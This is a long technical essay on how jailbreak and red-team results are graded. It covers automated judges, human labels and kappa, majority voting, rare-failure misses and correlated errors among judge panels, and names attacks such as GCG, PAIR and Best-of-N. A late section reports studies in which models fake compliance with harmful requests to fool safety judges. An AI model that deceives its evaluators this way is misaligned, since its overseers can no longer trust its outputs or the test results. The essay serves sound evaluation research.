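Gao cut every response to its first 512 tokens before grading. The HarmBench classifier still caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, so the limit can't have hidden much in that sample. But those responses came from older models, and the same limit could hide far more of what a current model writes in a long response. About 60% of the outputs that Zhou and colleagues used stopped mid-sentence because JailbreakBench had capped their length. This doesn't affect their comparison, since the cut came at the same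 point with and without the added text, but nobody can know whether some of the 300 supposed refusals would have gone on to comply.

Models that reason before answering can reach their token limit before they give an answer. The models Bin Safi tested had 700 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. In seven responses, Qwen2.5-7B refused the request in its reasoning and then left the answer empty. Bin Safi's rule counted these as refusals for two judges, while the grading program for the other six labelled them gibberish. The difference changed the share of non-refusals by at most 0.8 points. Counting these responses as refusals is fair because the reasoning did refuse. But when the reasoning was heading towards compliance, an empty answer is not evidence of safety, because a longer limit might have led to a harmful output. As a sensible precaution, Timm and colleagues gave the newest models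 they tested the largest output limit each provider allowed, which was 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 30,000 for Grok 4.5.

A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. The call may crash, the answer may not match the expected format, or the judging model may refuse to grade the material. If the grading program looks for the word "unsafe" and treats everything else as safe, each of these failures counts as a pass. Refusals are the most worrying because they are likely to occur on the most harmful outputs. Timm and colleagues had a related problem when they wanted models to rate their attack goals. Proprietary models frequently refused, so the team used open models instead.

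Failed verdicts have little effect when they are rare. In the study of ten languages, only eight of GPT-4o's verdicts failed with errors, and the researchers removed them from the totals. (Four of the eight appear to have been in Swahili, judging from the number of responses in each language.) The "invalid" labels matter much more. GPT-4o labeled 129 of the 311 Swahili responses unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41% if every invalid response was harmless, 59% if the invalid responses are left out, and 72% if they were all harmful. If "invalid" meant only gibberish, 41% is the right figure. If it also covered responses that GPT-4o could not understand, someone who reads Swahili would have to check those 94 responses to find the true rate.

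## Can human graders supply the ground truth?

Most recall figures for automated judges are measured against human labels, so errors in the labels affect the figures. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a human grader as another judge who can depart from the success criterion, just as a classifier can.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. A human grader catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless outputs, so 26 outputs are labelled harmful. A perfect automated judge would flag the 20 real failures but match only 16 of the 26 labels, so its measured recall would be 62%. A judge that repeated all the grader's mistakes would have a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 80%.

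### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check human labels by having two people grade the same outputs and counting how often they agree. When failures are rare, this count makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two people each flag 20 of 1,000 outputs, but only 10 outputs are flagged by both. They agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, even though they disagree about 20 of the 30 outputs that either of them flagged.

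Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by flagging at random, each at their own usual rate:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both people would pass an output by chance 96.04% of the time (0.98²) and both would flag it 0.04% of the time (0.02²), so chance agreement is 96.08%. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If each person had flagged 500 outputs and they had still disagreed on 20, kappa would be 0.96.

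Kappa is also unreliable when failures are rare. If two graders each flag one of 1,000 outputs, kappa is 1 when they pick the same output and slightly below 0 when they don't. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a study of requests for malicious code, credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing how agreement can be high while kappa is low, and uses raw agreement where one label dominates. Raw agreement would be a poor choice for a red team because it has the same weakness as accuracy when failures are rare. Publishing the counts is better.

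A recent example shows why. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label 1,050 responses from seven open models. They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66. The paper also gives a version of kappa adjusted for unbalanced labels, which comes out at 0.85, but with two categories this is only twice the raw agreement minus one. The totals that each person flagged imply these counts:

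| | Second person flagged | Second person passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person flagged | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First person passed | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

If the first person's labels are treated as correct, the second person has a recall of 58%. If the second's are treated as correct, the first has a recall of 90% and 68 false alarms. The choice of labels also changes the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge that Mishra and colleagues were checking. Its recall is 86% against the first person's labels and 91% against the second's, but its precision falls from 85% to 58%. The two sets of labels therefore give different answers about whether this judge raises too many false alarms.

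### How far people agree about harm

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives an early measurement of agreement between human graders. Crowdworkers attacked the company's models in conversation and rated their own success on a five-point scale. Three other people then reviewed each of 1,000 conversations and rated how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two graders, was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. The paper calls this poor to fair agreement. The reviewers had no written definition of "bad", so they may have applied different criteria for success.

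Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per item in *DICES Dataset*. They kept the ratings of 104 people in the United States, each of whom graded all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A rater's verdict counted as unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five more experts verified the label.

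The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The experts labeled 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the crowd labeled them safe, and the reverse was true for only 4%. The sampling plan aimed for about half of the labels to be unsafe. If the expert labels were split that way, the crowd's majority labeled as safe roughly 60% of the conversations that the experts considered unsafe.

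Newer studies often report better agreement. In *Code Red!* (2025), three of its authors labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests after discussing the definitions and choosing examples. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated outputs from four models on a five-point scale. *SalamahBench* (2026) covers harmful prompts in Arabic, and *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) covers AI agents that operate a phone. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately used prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified.

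| Study | Items graded | Graders | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | 1,000 conversations | 3 reviewers each | 0.55 |
| *Code Red!* | 1,000 responses | 3 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Outputs of four models | 17 | 0.80 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 1,050 responses | 2 | 0.66 |
| *SalamahBench* | 500 prompts | 2 | 0.82 |
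| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | 198 agent outputs | 2 experts | 0.69 to 0.85 (95% interval) |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 225 borderline prompts | 2 or more each | 0.55 |

These figures don't show that people have become better at grading since 2022. The studies use different scales and different mixes of harmful and harmless material, both of which affect kappa. In two of them, people graded prompts, which may be easier than grading outputs because nobody has to decide whether an answer would work. The labellers of *Code Red!* had worked out the definitions together, so their high agreement is weak evidence of how consistently other people would apply those definitions.

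Agreement also varies within a study. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, it was 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If few of Claude's outputs were harmful, that rarity alone could explain much of the gap, as it does in the worked example.

### Slips, missing knowledge and contested harms

We can't tell from a low kappa why graders disagree. Some disagreements are slips. The labellers of *Code Red!* often marked a response as a plain answer because they had overlooked a short warning in a long text. Crowdworkers may also rush. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their original 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. When a grader slips, there is still a right label, and the grader will usually accept it when somebody points to the passage.

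Other disagreements arise because graders lack relevant knowledge. The 2022 Anthropic paper notes that judging some of its conversations required expertise the crowdworkers may not have had. It is hard to judge how harmful an answer about bombs or methamphetamine is without knowing about weapons or chemistry. A lay grader may flag a confident but nonsensical answer as harmful, or pass a terse one that would alarm a chemist. Agreement figures can miss this kind of error, because three graders who know no chemistry may well agree on the same wrong rating.

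Experts may disagree about whether the instructions work, even though that question too has a right answer. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians' agreement on how to treat patients described to them was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.2 to 0.4. Treatment decisions involve weighing risks, so they are probably harder to agree on than whether a piece of code runs. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one expert's label as the truth.

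For contested harms, there may be no ground truth for human graders to supply. Two people can read a joke about an ethnic group carefully, understand it equally well, and still disagree about whether it is a harmful stereotype. A company is entitled to write a policy that settles which answer the judge should give. Recall then measures how well the judge follows that policy, even if some of the people affected reject it.

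Some evidence suggests that contested categories are harder to grade. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination. But kappa here measures agreement between people and a model, and it was only 0.68 for harmless control prompts, so the gap is weak evidence of how much people disagree with each other.

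In practice, the causes of disagreement between graders are mixed together. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise caused by careless raters or a badly designed task. A red team can start by returning disputed outputs to their graders with each other's reasons and, for technical material, an expert's explanation. Disagreements that remain are more likely to be about values.

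### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Many teams settle disagreements between graders by majority vote. This works well for slips, because most graders won't make the same slip on the same output, but it works badly when most graders don't recognise a harm.

Suppose 30% of the people in a large pool would recognise a certain harm, such as a coded slur familiar only to the group it targets. A team draws its graders at random from this pool. The table compares the chance that the panel flags an output containing this harm with the chance for a harm that 70% of people would recognise.

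| Graders | Majority flags it (70% recognise it) | Majority flags it (30% recognise it) | At least one flags it (30% recognise it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 83% |
| 7 | 87% | 13% | 92% |

Adding graders makes the majority *less* likely to flag the second harm. The same applies to knowledge, so one chemist on a panel of five will lose the vote on whether a synthesis would work. (Panels of automated judges raise the further question of whether their errors are independent.)

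Flagging an output whenever any grader objects avoids this but produces more false positives. If each grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, a panel of seven will flag about 13% of them. A more selective rule would send every output with at least one flag to someone who can check the stated reason.

### People miss what is rare

Even a competent grader with a clear success criterion may miss more failures when failures are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These figures are as reported in a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists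 replications with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage images and driving hazards.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

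Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real, and they still missed more there.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

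The rarity of each *kind* of target may matter as well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A grader who reviews thousands of outputs and often sees fake news might similarly overlook the one output that leaks a private address.

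No published study appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect in people who grade AI outputs or moderate online text. The nearest evidence is in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), which mentions policy-violating content as a reason to study the problem but reports experiments on images of blood cells. Students sorted the images into cancerous and healthy cells, knowing in advance what share was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority of seven judgements raised the miss rate further. Majority voting increases errors when most judges are wrong, and the 30% column of the table shows the same effect more strongly.

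A similar effect seems likely in red teaming, where a grader may read hundreds of refusals in a row. But it could be smaller, or even reversed. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right, and red-team graders rarely are. In some classification tasks without such feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count milder cases as targets. In a lesion search reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence made no difference, possibly because the task was easy. An output that openly gives bomb-making instructions may be just as easy to spot.

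If the effect does carry over, human labels will be more reliable on a sample enriched with likely failures than on an ordinary run. Mishra and colleagues seem to have used an enriched sample, since Gemini flagged 15.5% of it and only about 4% of their full collection. But human graders' recall on such a sample may not hold when they grade an ordinary run.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

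Double grading followed by adjudication is the standard remedy for slips. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, two experts graded each output without seeing the model's name, the automated scores or each other's labels. They marked the cases they were unsure about, and a third expert adjudicated. If two people each catch 70% of failures and their misses are independent, together they will catch 91%. Adjudication can also take little extra work. In the sample from Mishra and colleagues, it would mean a third reading of 78 of the 1,050 responses.

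However, nobody would reread the 879 responses that both people passed, so any failures they both missed would go undetected. Two people who have read the same long run of refusals, or who lack the same knowledge, are likely to miss some of the same failures. A team could add a random sample of these responses to the ones the adjudicator reviews, without saying which they are.

Many projects lack the resources to grade everything twice. *SalamahBench* double-graded 500 prompts, found 94.4% agreement, and then used one grader for each of the remaining 10,254, which saved nearly half of the work. At the same rate of disagreement, a second grader would have disputed about 570 of the single-graded labels.

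The low-prevalence effect is harder to treat. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of common targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% but varied it among the practice images that gave feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, as did a statistical correction for people's tendency to give probabilities that were too low. A red team could copy these methods fairly easily, but no one has yet tested whether they work on text.

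Expert panels are the obvious remedy for missing knowledge, and they could have far fewer outputs to label if lay graders flagged the ones they couldn't judge. The 2022 Anthropic paper suggests this option. It relies on lay graders noticing what they don't know, so it would be safer to send experts all outputs on subjects such as chemistry, including those that look harmless. The experts should label independently before they confer. In the dataset from Aroyo and colleagues, one expert gave the label and the others verified it, so it is hard to know how often they would have disagreed if each had labelled independently.

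None of this produces a single correct label for a contested harm. Aroyo and colleagues recommend keeping the full distribution of votes in such cases. A red team could then report a judge's recall separately for outputs that most people consider harmful and for outputs that, say, only a fifth consider harmful. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, found that language models do worse on content that moderators dispute, so dropping disputed outputs from a validation set will probably make a judge look better than it is.

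The difficulty is that this takes many people. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 ratings per conversation, while most labelling projects use three to five. With five graders, a harm that 30% of people would recognise gets no flags 17% of the time, and the record looks the same as for an output nobody would object to.

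## Does agreement among judges show that they are right?

Human labels are slow to collect and, for some harms, disputed, so researchers often compare automated judges with one another and treat agreement as a sign that the verdicts are right. Some replace the single judge with a panel that votes. Both practices depend on judges making different mistakes. If two judges miss the same harmful outputs, they will agree about them, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistakes.

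### How far the rate moves when only the judge changes

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* had five recent models grade the same 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%. The first four models agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of the attempts and with Gemini on 53% to 59%.

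Gemini may be the faulty judge, but the same figures would appear if the other four shared an overly lenient idea of what counts as a success. Only labels from outside the panel could show which explanation is right. Gemini judged 80% of the attempts unsuccessful, so under the study's four-of-five rule, those attempts count as successes only if the other four judges all say so.

Specialised classifiers can differ as much. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, two recent safety classifiers gave attack-success rates about 30% apart on two of the tested models.

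*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in Garak, an open-source scanner. Garak runs large collections of attacks against a model and reports a success rate for each category. Most of its built-in judges are fixed rules, such as keyword searches. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They graded each response with Garak's own judge and with Grok 4.1, using a general grading prompt for Grok.

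In 22 of the 25 categories, the two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in the Misleading category they disagreed on 97%.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 regrade the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses and Grok matched it on 89%. Garak's judges matched it more often than Grok did in four categories, so it makes sense to replace only the weak ones. Replacing 17 judges raised the match to 89.9%, while replacing all 22 gave 89.3% and added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

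Erez and colleagues report that a success rate can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. This is an upper limit, not an observed change, because they set the width of each interval by how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

GPT-5.2 is also a fallible judge, though a fairly good one here. It matched the first author's labels on 93% of 200 responses, with ten false alarms and four misses. The first phase is a bigger weakness for catching misses, because GPT-5.2 regrades only the categories where the first two judges disagree. If both judges miss the same failures in a category, that category will look stable and get no further check.

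Judge error and unclear harm criteria are less of a problem for a study that compares two conditions under the same judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) rescored stored responses with four judges. The success rates depended heavily on the judge, partly because the judges differed on whether the structure of an attack without its harmful content counts as a success. However, replacing the study's original judge, gpt-5-nano, with gpt-5-mini did not change the direction of its main comparison between two versions of the attacks.

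Such comparisons are reliable only if the judge makes similar errors in both conditions, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the judge's error rates may differ between attacks.

### Four judges that failed on the same outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared judges with human labels and with each other. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and attacked four open models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. They used five attacks:

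- plain requests, repeated many times
- GCG
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt
- Best-of-N, which makes many small random changes to a prompt and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful

A StrongREJECT classifier screened the outputs, and people labelled the flagged ones using the five-level compliance scale, counting level 3 and above as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on these outputs: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge.

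For the main test, they balanced harmful and harmless outputs within each combination of model and attack. This left 2,746 outputs, and guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Changing the score cutoff didn't solve the problem either. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

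The researchers measured agreement with a concordance score. If *p* is the share of judges that flag an output, then

concordance = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels.

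In a second, more direct test of the overlap, the researchers set one judge aside and looked at the outputs that all the others had misgraded. If the judges' errors were independent, the judge set aside would have been right about as often as usual, which was a little over half the time. It was right on only 17% to 30% of these outputs, depending on the judge, so adding it to the panel would usually have added another wrong vote.

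The paper gives the number of labelled outputs as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so the percentages don't match the counts. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm. If so, only about 22% of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful.

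The study's most important limit is that people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed (discussed in the next section). This selection also makes the task unusually hard, because it removes most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise.

Judges did much better on other samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of one dataset and HarmBench on 88.3%. On another dataset, which left out refusals, the best judge reached 95.2% agreement. So leaving out refusals does not by itself lower judges' accuracy to chance. The screening by StrongREJECT probably matters more, since it left a sample full of outputs that StrongREJECT had already misjudged.

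The human labels also ignored whether the content was correct, so a judge that rates an eager but useless answer as harmless is marked wrong, even if its own criterion requires real harm. If several judges used such a criterion, their shared definition would look like a shared error. This can't fully explain the results, because the HarmBench classifier's criteria also count a model's failed attempt at a harmful task as a success.

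### What the correction did to Best-of-N

Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request in this study, and a single flagged output is usually enough to count the request as met. With 10,000 attempts per request, if a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, the attack would appear to succeed on about 63% of requests, even against a model that never fails.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. To use invented figures, if Best-of-N had a reported rate of 90% but only 20% of the judge's flags on its outputs were correct, its corrected rate would be 18%. An attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% would have a higher corrected rate, 30%. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest reported rate of any attack and the lowest corrected rate.

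The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If 22% of flags are right, ten independent flags give a 92% chance of at least one real failure. Outputs for the same request often resemble each other, though, so one false alarm makes others more likely and the true chance will be lower.

Multiplying a rate by the judge's precision can only reduce it, because this removes false alarms without adding back missed failures. It is therefore a poor correction for a company that wants to know whether its own low rate is too low. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge checked on individual responses needs another check when its scores also select which responses to keep, as in Best-of-N.

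### How many judges is a panel worth?

The survey correction that Kaur applied to families of similar prompts also works for judges. A panel of n judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better of two responses. Their main panel of ten judges used five small open models, each with two prompts. With a correlation of 0.21, the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

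Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a general set of response pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. On 300 pairs from a dataset of human preferences about safety, the correlation among the three was 0.60.

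Agreement is still some evidence that judges are right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored their answers against the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their answer was wrong on 9.1% of those. When at least one model dissented, the models' majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time. Unanimous answers were more reliable, but only about 0.02% of them would have been wrong if the models had made errors independently. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

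Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible answers. Neither study had judges give yes-or-no verdicts on red-team outputs, and both report a single correlation for all kinds of error. A red team would need the correlation among misses, which could be higher or lower.

### What voting does to misses and false alarms

Suppose three judges each catch 60% of harmful outputs. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a harmful output with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so a rule that counts an output as harmful when *any* judge flags it will catch 93.6% of harmful outputs. A majority vote, which needs at least two flags, will catch 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. If the judges all miss the same outputs, both rules will catch 60%.

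Real panels probably fall in between. In the "partly shared" column below, half of the harmful outputs are easy and each judge catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each judge catches 30%. Each judge's overall recall is still 60%.

| Rule | Recall, independent misses | Recall, partly shared misses | Recall, fully shared misses | False-alarm rate, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
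| One judge | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three flags | 93.6% | 82.8% | 60% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag | 64.8% | 59.4% | 60% | 0.7% |
| All three flag | 21.6% | 37.8% | 60% | 0.01% |

Majority voting is very good at removing false alarms but barely reduces misses. When judges share some of their misses, it does slightly worse than a single judge because the majority can outvote the few that recognise a harm, as can also happen among people.

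In a run of 1,000 outputs of which 20 are harmful, the any-flag rule catches about 19 of them instead of 12, but raises about 140 false alarms instead of 49. Only about one flag in eight is correct, so the share of outputs flagged would be useless as a reported failure rate. The rule is quite good for choosing which outputs a person should read, because it cuts the reading from 1,000 outputs to about 160.

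Many jailbreak researchers prefer strict rules because they worry about exaggerated success rates. *MT-JailBench* (2026) required three judges to agree before it counted an attack as successful. Success rates fell most for attacks that permissive judges had previously graded. Some of the discarded successes may have been real, and the drop in the rate doesn't show how many. Timm and colleagues required three scores to all clear a threshold. Their rule has the same weakness, and human labels revealed the resulting misses.

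### When a panel helps

The case for panels is strongest when nobody knows which judge is best. According to Kohli, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli argues that this study compared panels with the average judge, and that the best judge is harder to beat. The next table gives both comparisons where the figures allow it.

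| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges of attack success (Erez and colleagues) | 85.5% | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Nine models, general response pairs (Kohli) | not given | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Three frontier models, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 71% | not given | 68.0% |
| Five small open models, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 65% | not given | 69.0% |
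| The five small models and six frontier models, safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 67% | not given | 71.3% |

In most rows the vote beats the average member, so a team without human labels is probably better off with a panel than with a judge picked at random. But the vote rarely beats the best member. The first panel would have been right about 93% of the time if its judges' errors had been independent within each attack category. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that no jury clearly beat its best member on any of seven sets of graded answers.

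The three frontier models did slightly worse as a panel than they did individually, on average, though with only 300 pairs this could be chance. Adding weaker models to a frontier panel seems to help because the two groups make different mistakes. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges, while its six frontier models alone were equivalent to about two. Adding weaker models doesn't always help, since on the general response pairs the panel of three frontier models scored 93.3% and the mixed panel scored 91.5%.

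A team with human labels can choose its judges and voting rule by testing them against those labels. Hossain and colleagues did this with about 100 trusted labels. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, selected a panel of language-model judges by testing candidates on 859 human-labelled responses. They still found that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe.

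Their rubric also shows that graders can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons. It gives one score for treating harmful behaviour as acceptable and another for providing practical help, and for most harms a top score on either makes the response a violation. When nine people graded 40 responses to test the rubric, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on the first score and 0.63 on the second. Two graders who call a response harmful for different reasons may well disagree about the next one, so a team that records only verdicts could overestimate how similarly its judges will grade new outputs.

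## Why do many audits find false alarms and not misses?

Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to call safe responses unsafe, and other researchers report the same bias. The evidence that this is the usual error is good, but much of it comes from tests that could not have revealed a miss. If false alarms are the usual error, most published attack-success rates are too high and misses are a minor concern.

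### Answers that only sound harmful

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many apparent jailbreaks are just failed answers. Some argue against the request, and others drift off the subject, get the facts wrong or make no sense. Their judge, BabyBLUE, runs the HarmBench classifier first, then runs further checks on the outputs it flags, such as executing code or comparing a chemistry answer with an expert's. On a set of 100 new and revised requests, one version of GCG had a success rate of 51% against Llama 2 7B under a keyword rule, 28% under the HarmBench classifier and 9% under BabyBLUE.

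Newer models presumably write fewer garbled answers than those older ones, but jailbreaks can also make a capable model's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, so that they could check the jailbroken answers against known solutions. Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 92%. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) says that most automated judges still focus on whether an output is harmful, with little regard for its quality or correctness.

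Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether judges notice when the facts are wrong. They wrote 50 answers containing real criminal knowledge, then gradually replaced the facts with made-up ones while keeping the malicious tone. Four language models graded the answers using five prompts from earlier studies. With JailbreakBench's prompt, the models flagged 98% to 100% of the answers that had no real facts left. Results depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B flagged none of these answers with one prompt but at least 92% with each of the other four.

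Some models write useless answers on purpose. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking compliance. Many chose to fake compliance, though GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The researchers then told the models to write convincing fakes and scored the results with eight judges. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote better ones.

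These studies are a good reason to distrust a high attack-success rate. (Under HarmBench's criteria, some of these failed attempts would still count as successes, though a deliberate fake is not really an attempt.) They are much weaker evidence about misses. The fakes and the answers that had lost all their facts were supposed to be harmless, so a judge could err only by flagging them, and a judge that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. The original Llama Guard did best of the eight judges on the fakes, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to its low false-alarm rate and "exceptionally high" miss rate.

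Yan and colleagues also graded the original answers with all their facts intact, and the verdicts varied with the grading prompt. Since all these answers were harmful, some judges must have missed real harm.

False alarms can cause a red team to overlook real failures. In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to fake its answers and attacked it with a version of GCG on 50 requests. The attack soon produced outputs that the HarmBench classifier scored as harmful. A lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, marked 96% of these outputs as fakes. A search that stops at the first output scored as harmful would end with the fake. A reviewer who later rejected the fake would record the goal as unmet, even though a longer search might have found a real failure.

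### What a check of flagged outputs can show

*Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a new jailbreak with an average success rate of 94.7% across 11 models on AdvBench. Three language models vote on whether each attack succeeded. To check this panel, two experts read 120 outputs that it had flagged and confirmed 94.2% of them as harmful, with a kappa of 0.87.

The paper correctly describes this as a measure of precision, though elsewhere it uses the looser term "judge accuracy". A sceptical reader of an attack paper will ask about precision, and with an average success rate this high, misses could add only about five percentage points. But the same panel also produced the paper's low success rates. It graded the new attack as failing on 38.6% of AdvBench requests to Claude Opus 4.5, and an older attack, PAIR, as failing on 96.3%. Anyone citing those figures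 as evidence that Opus 4.5 resists attack would need to know how many successes the panel missed. The human check can't show this because it included no outputs that the panel had graded as failed attacks, and none from Opus 4.5.

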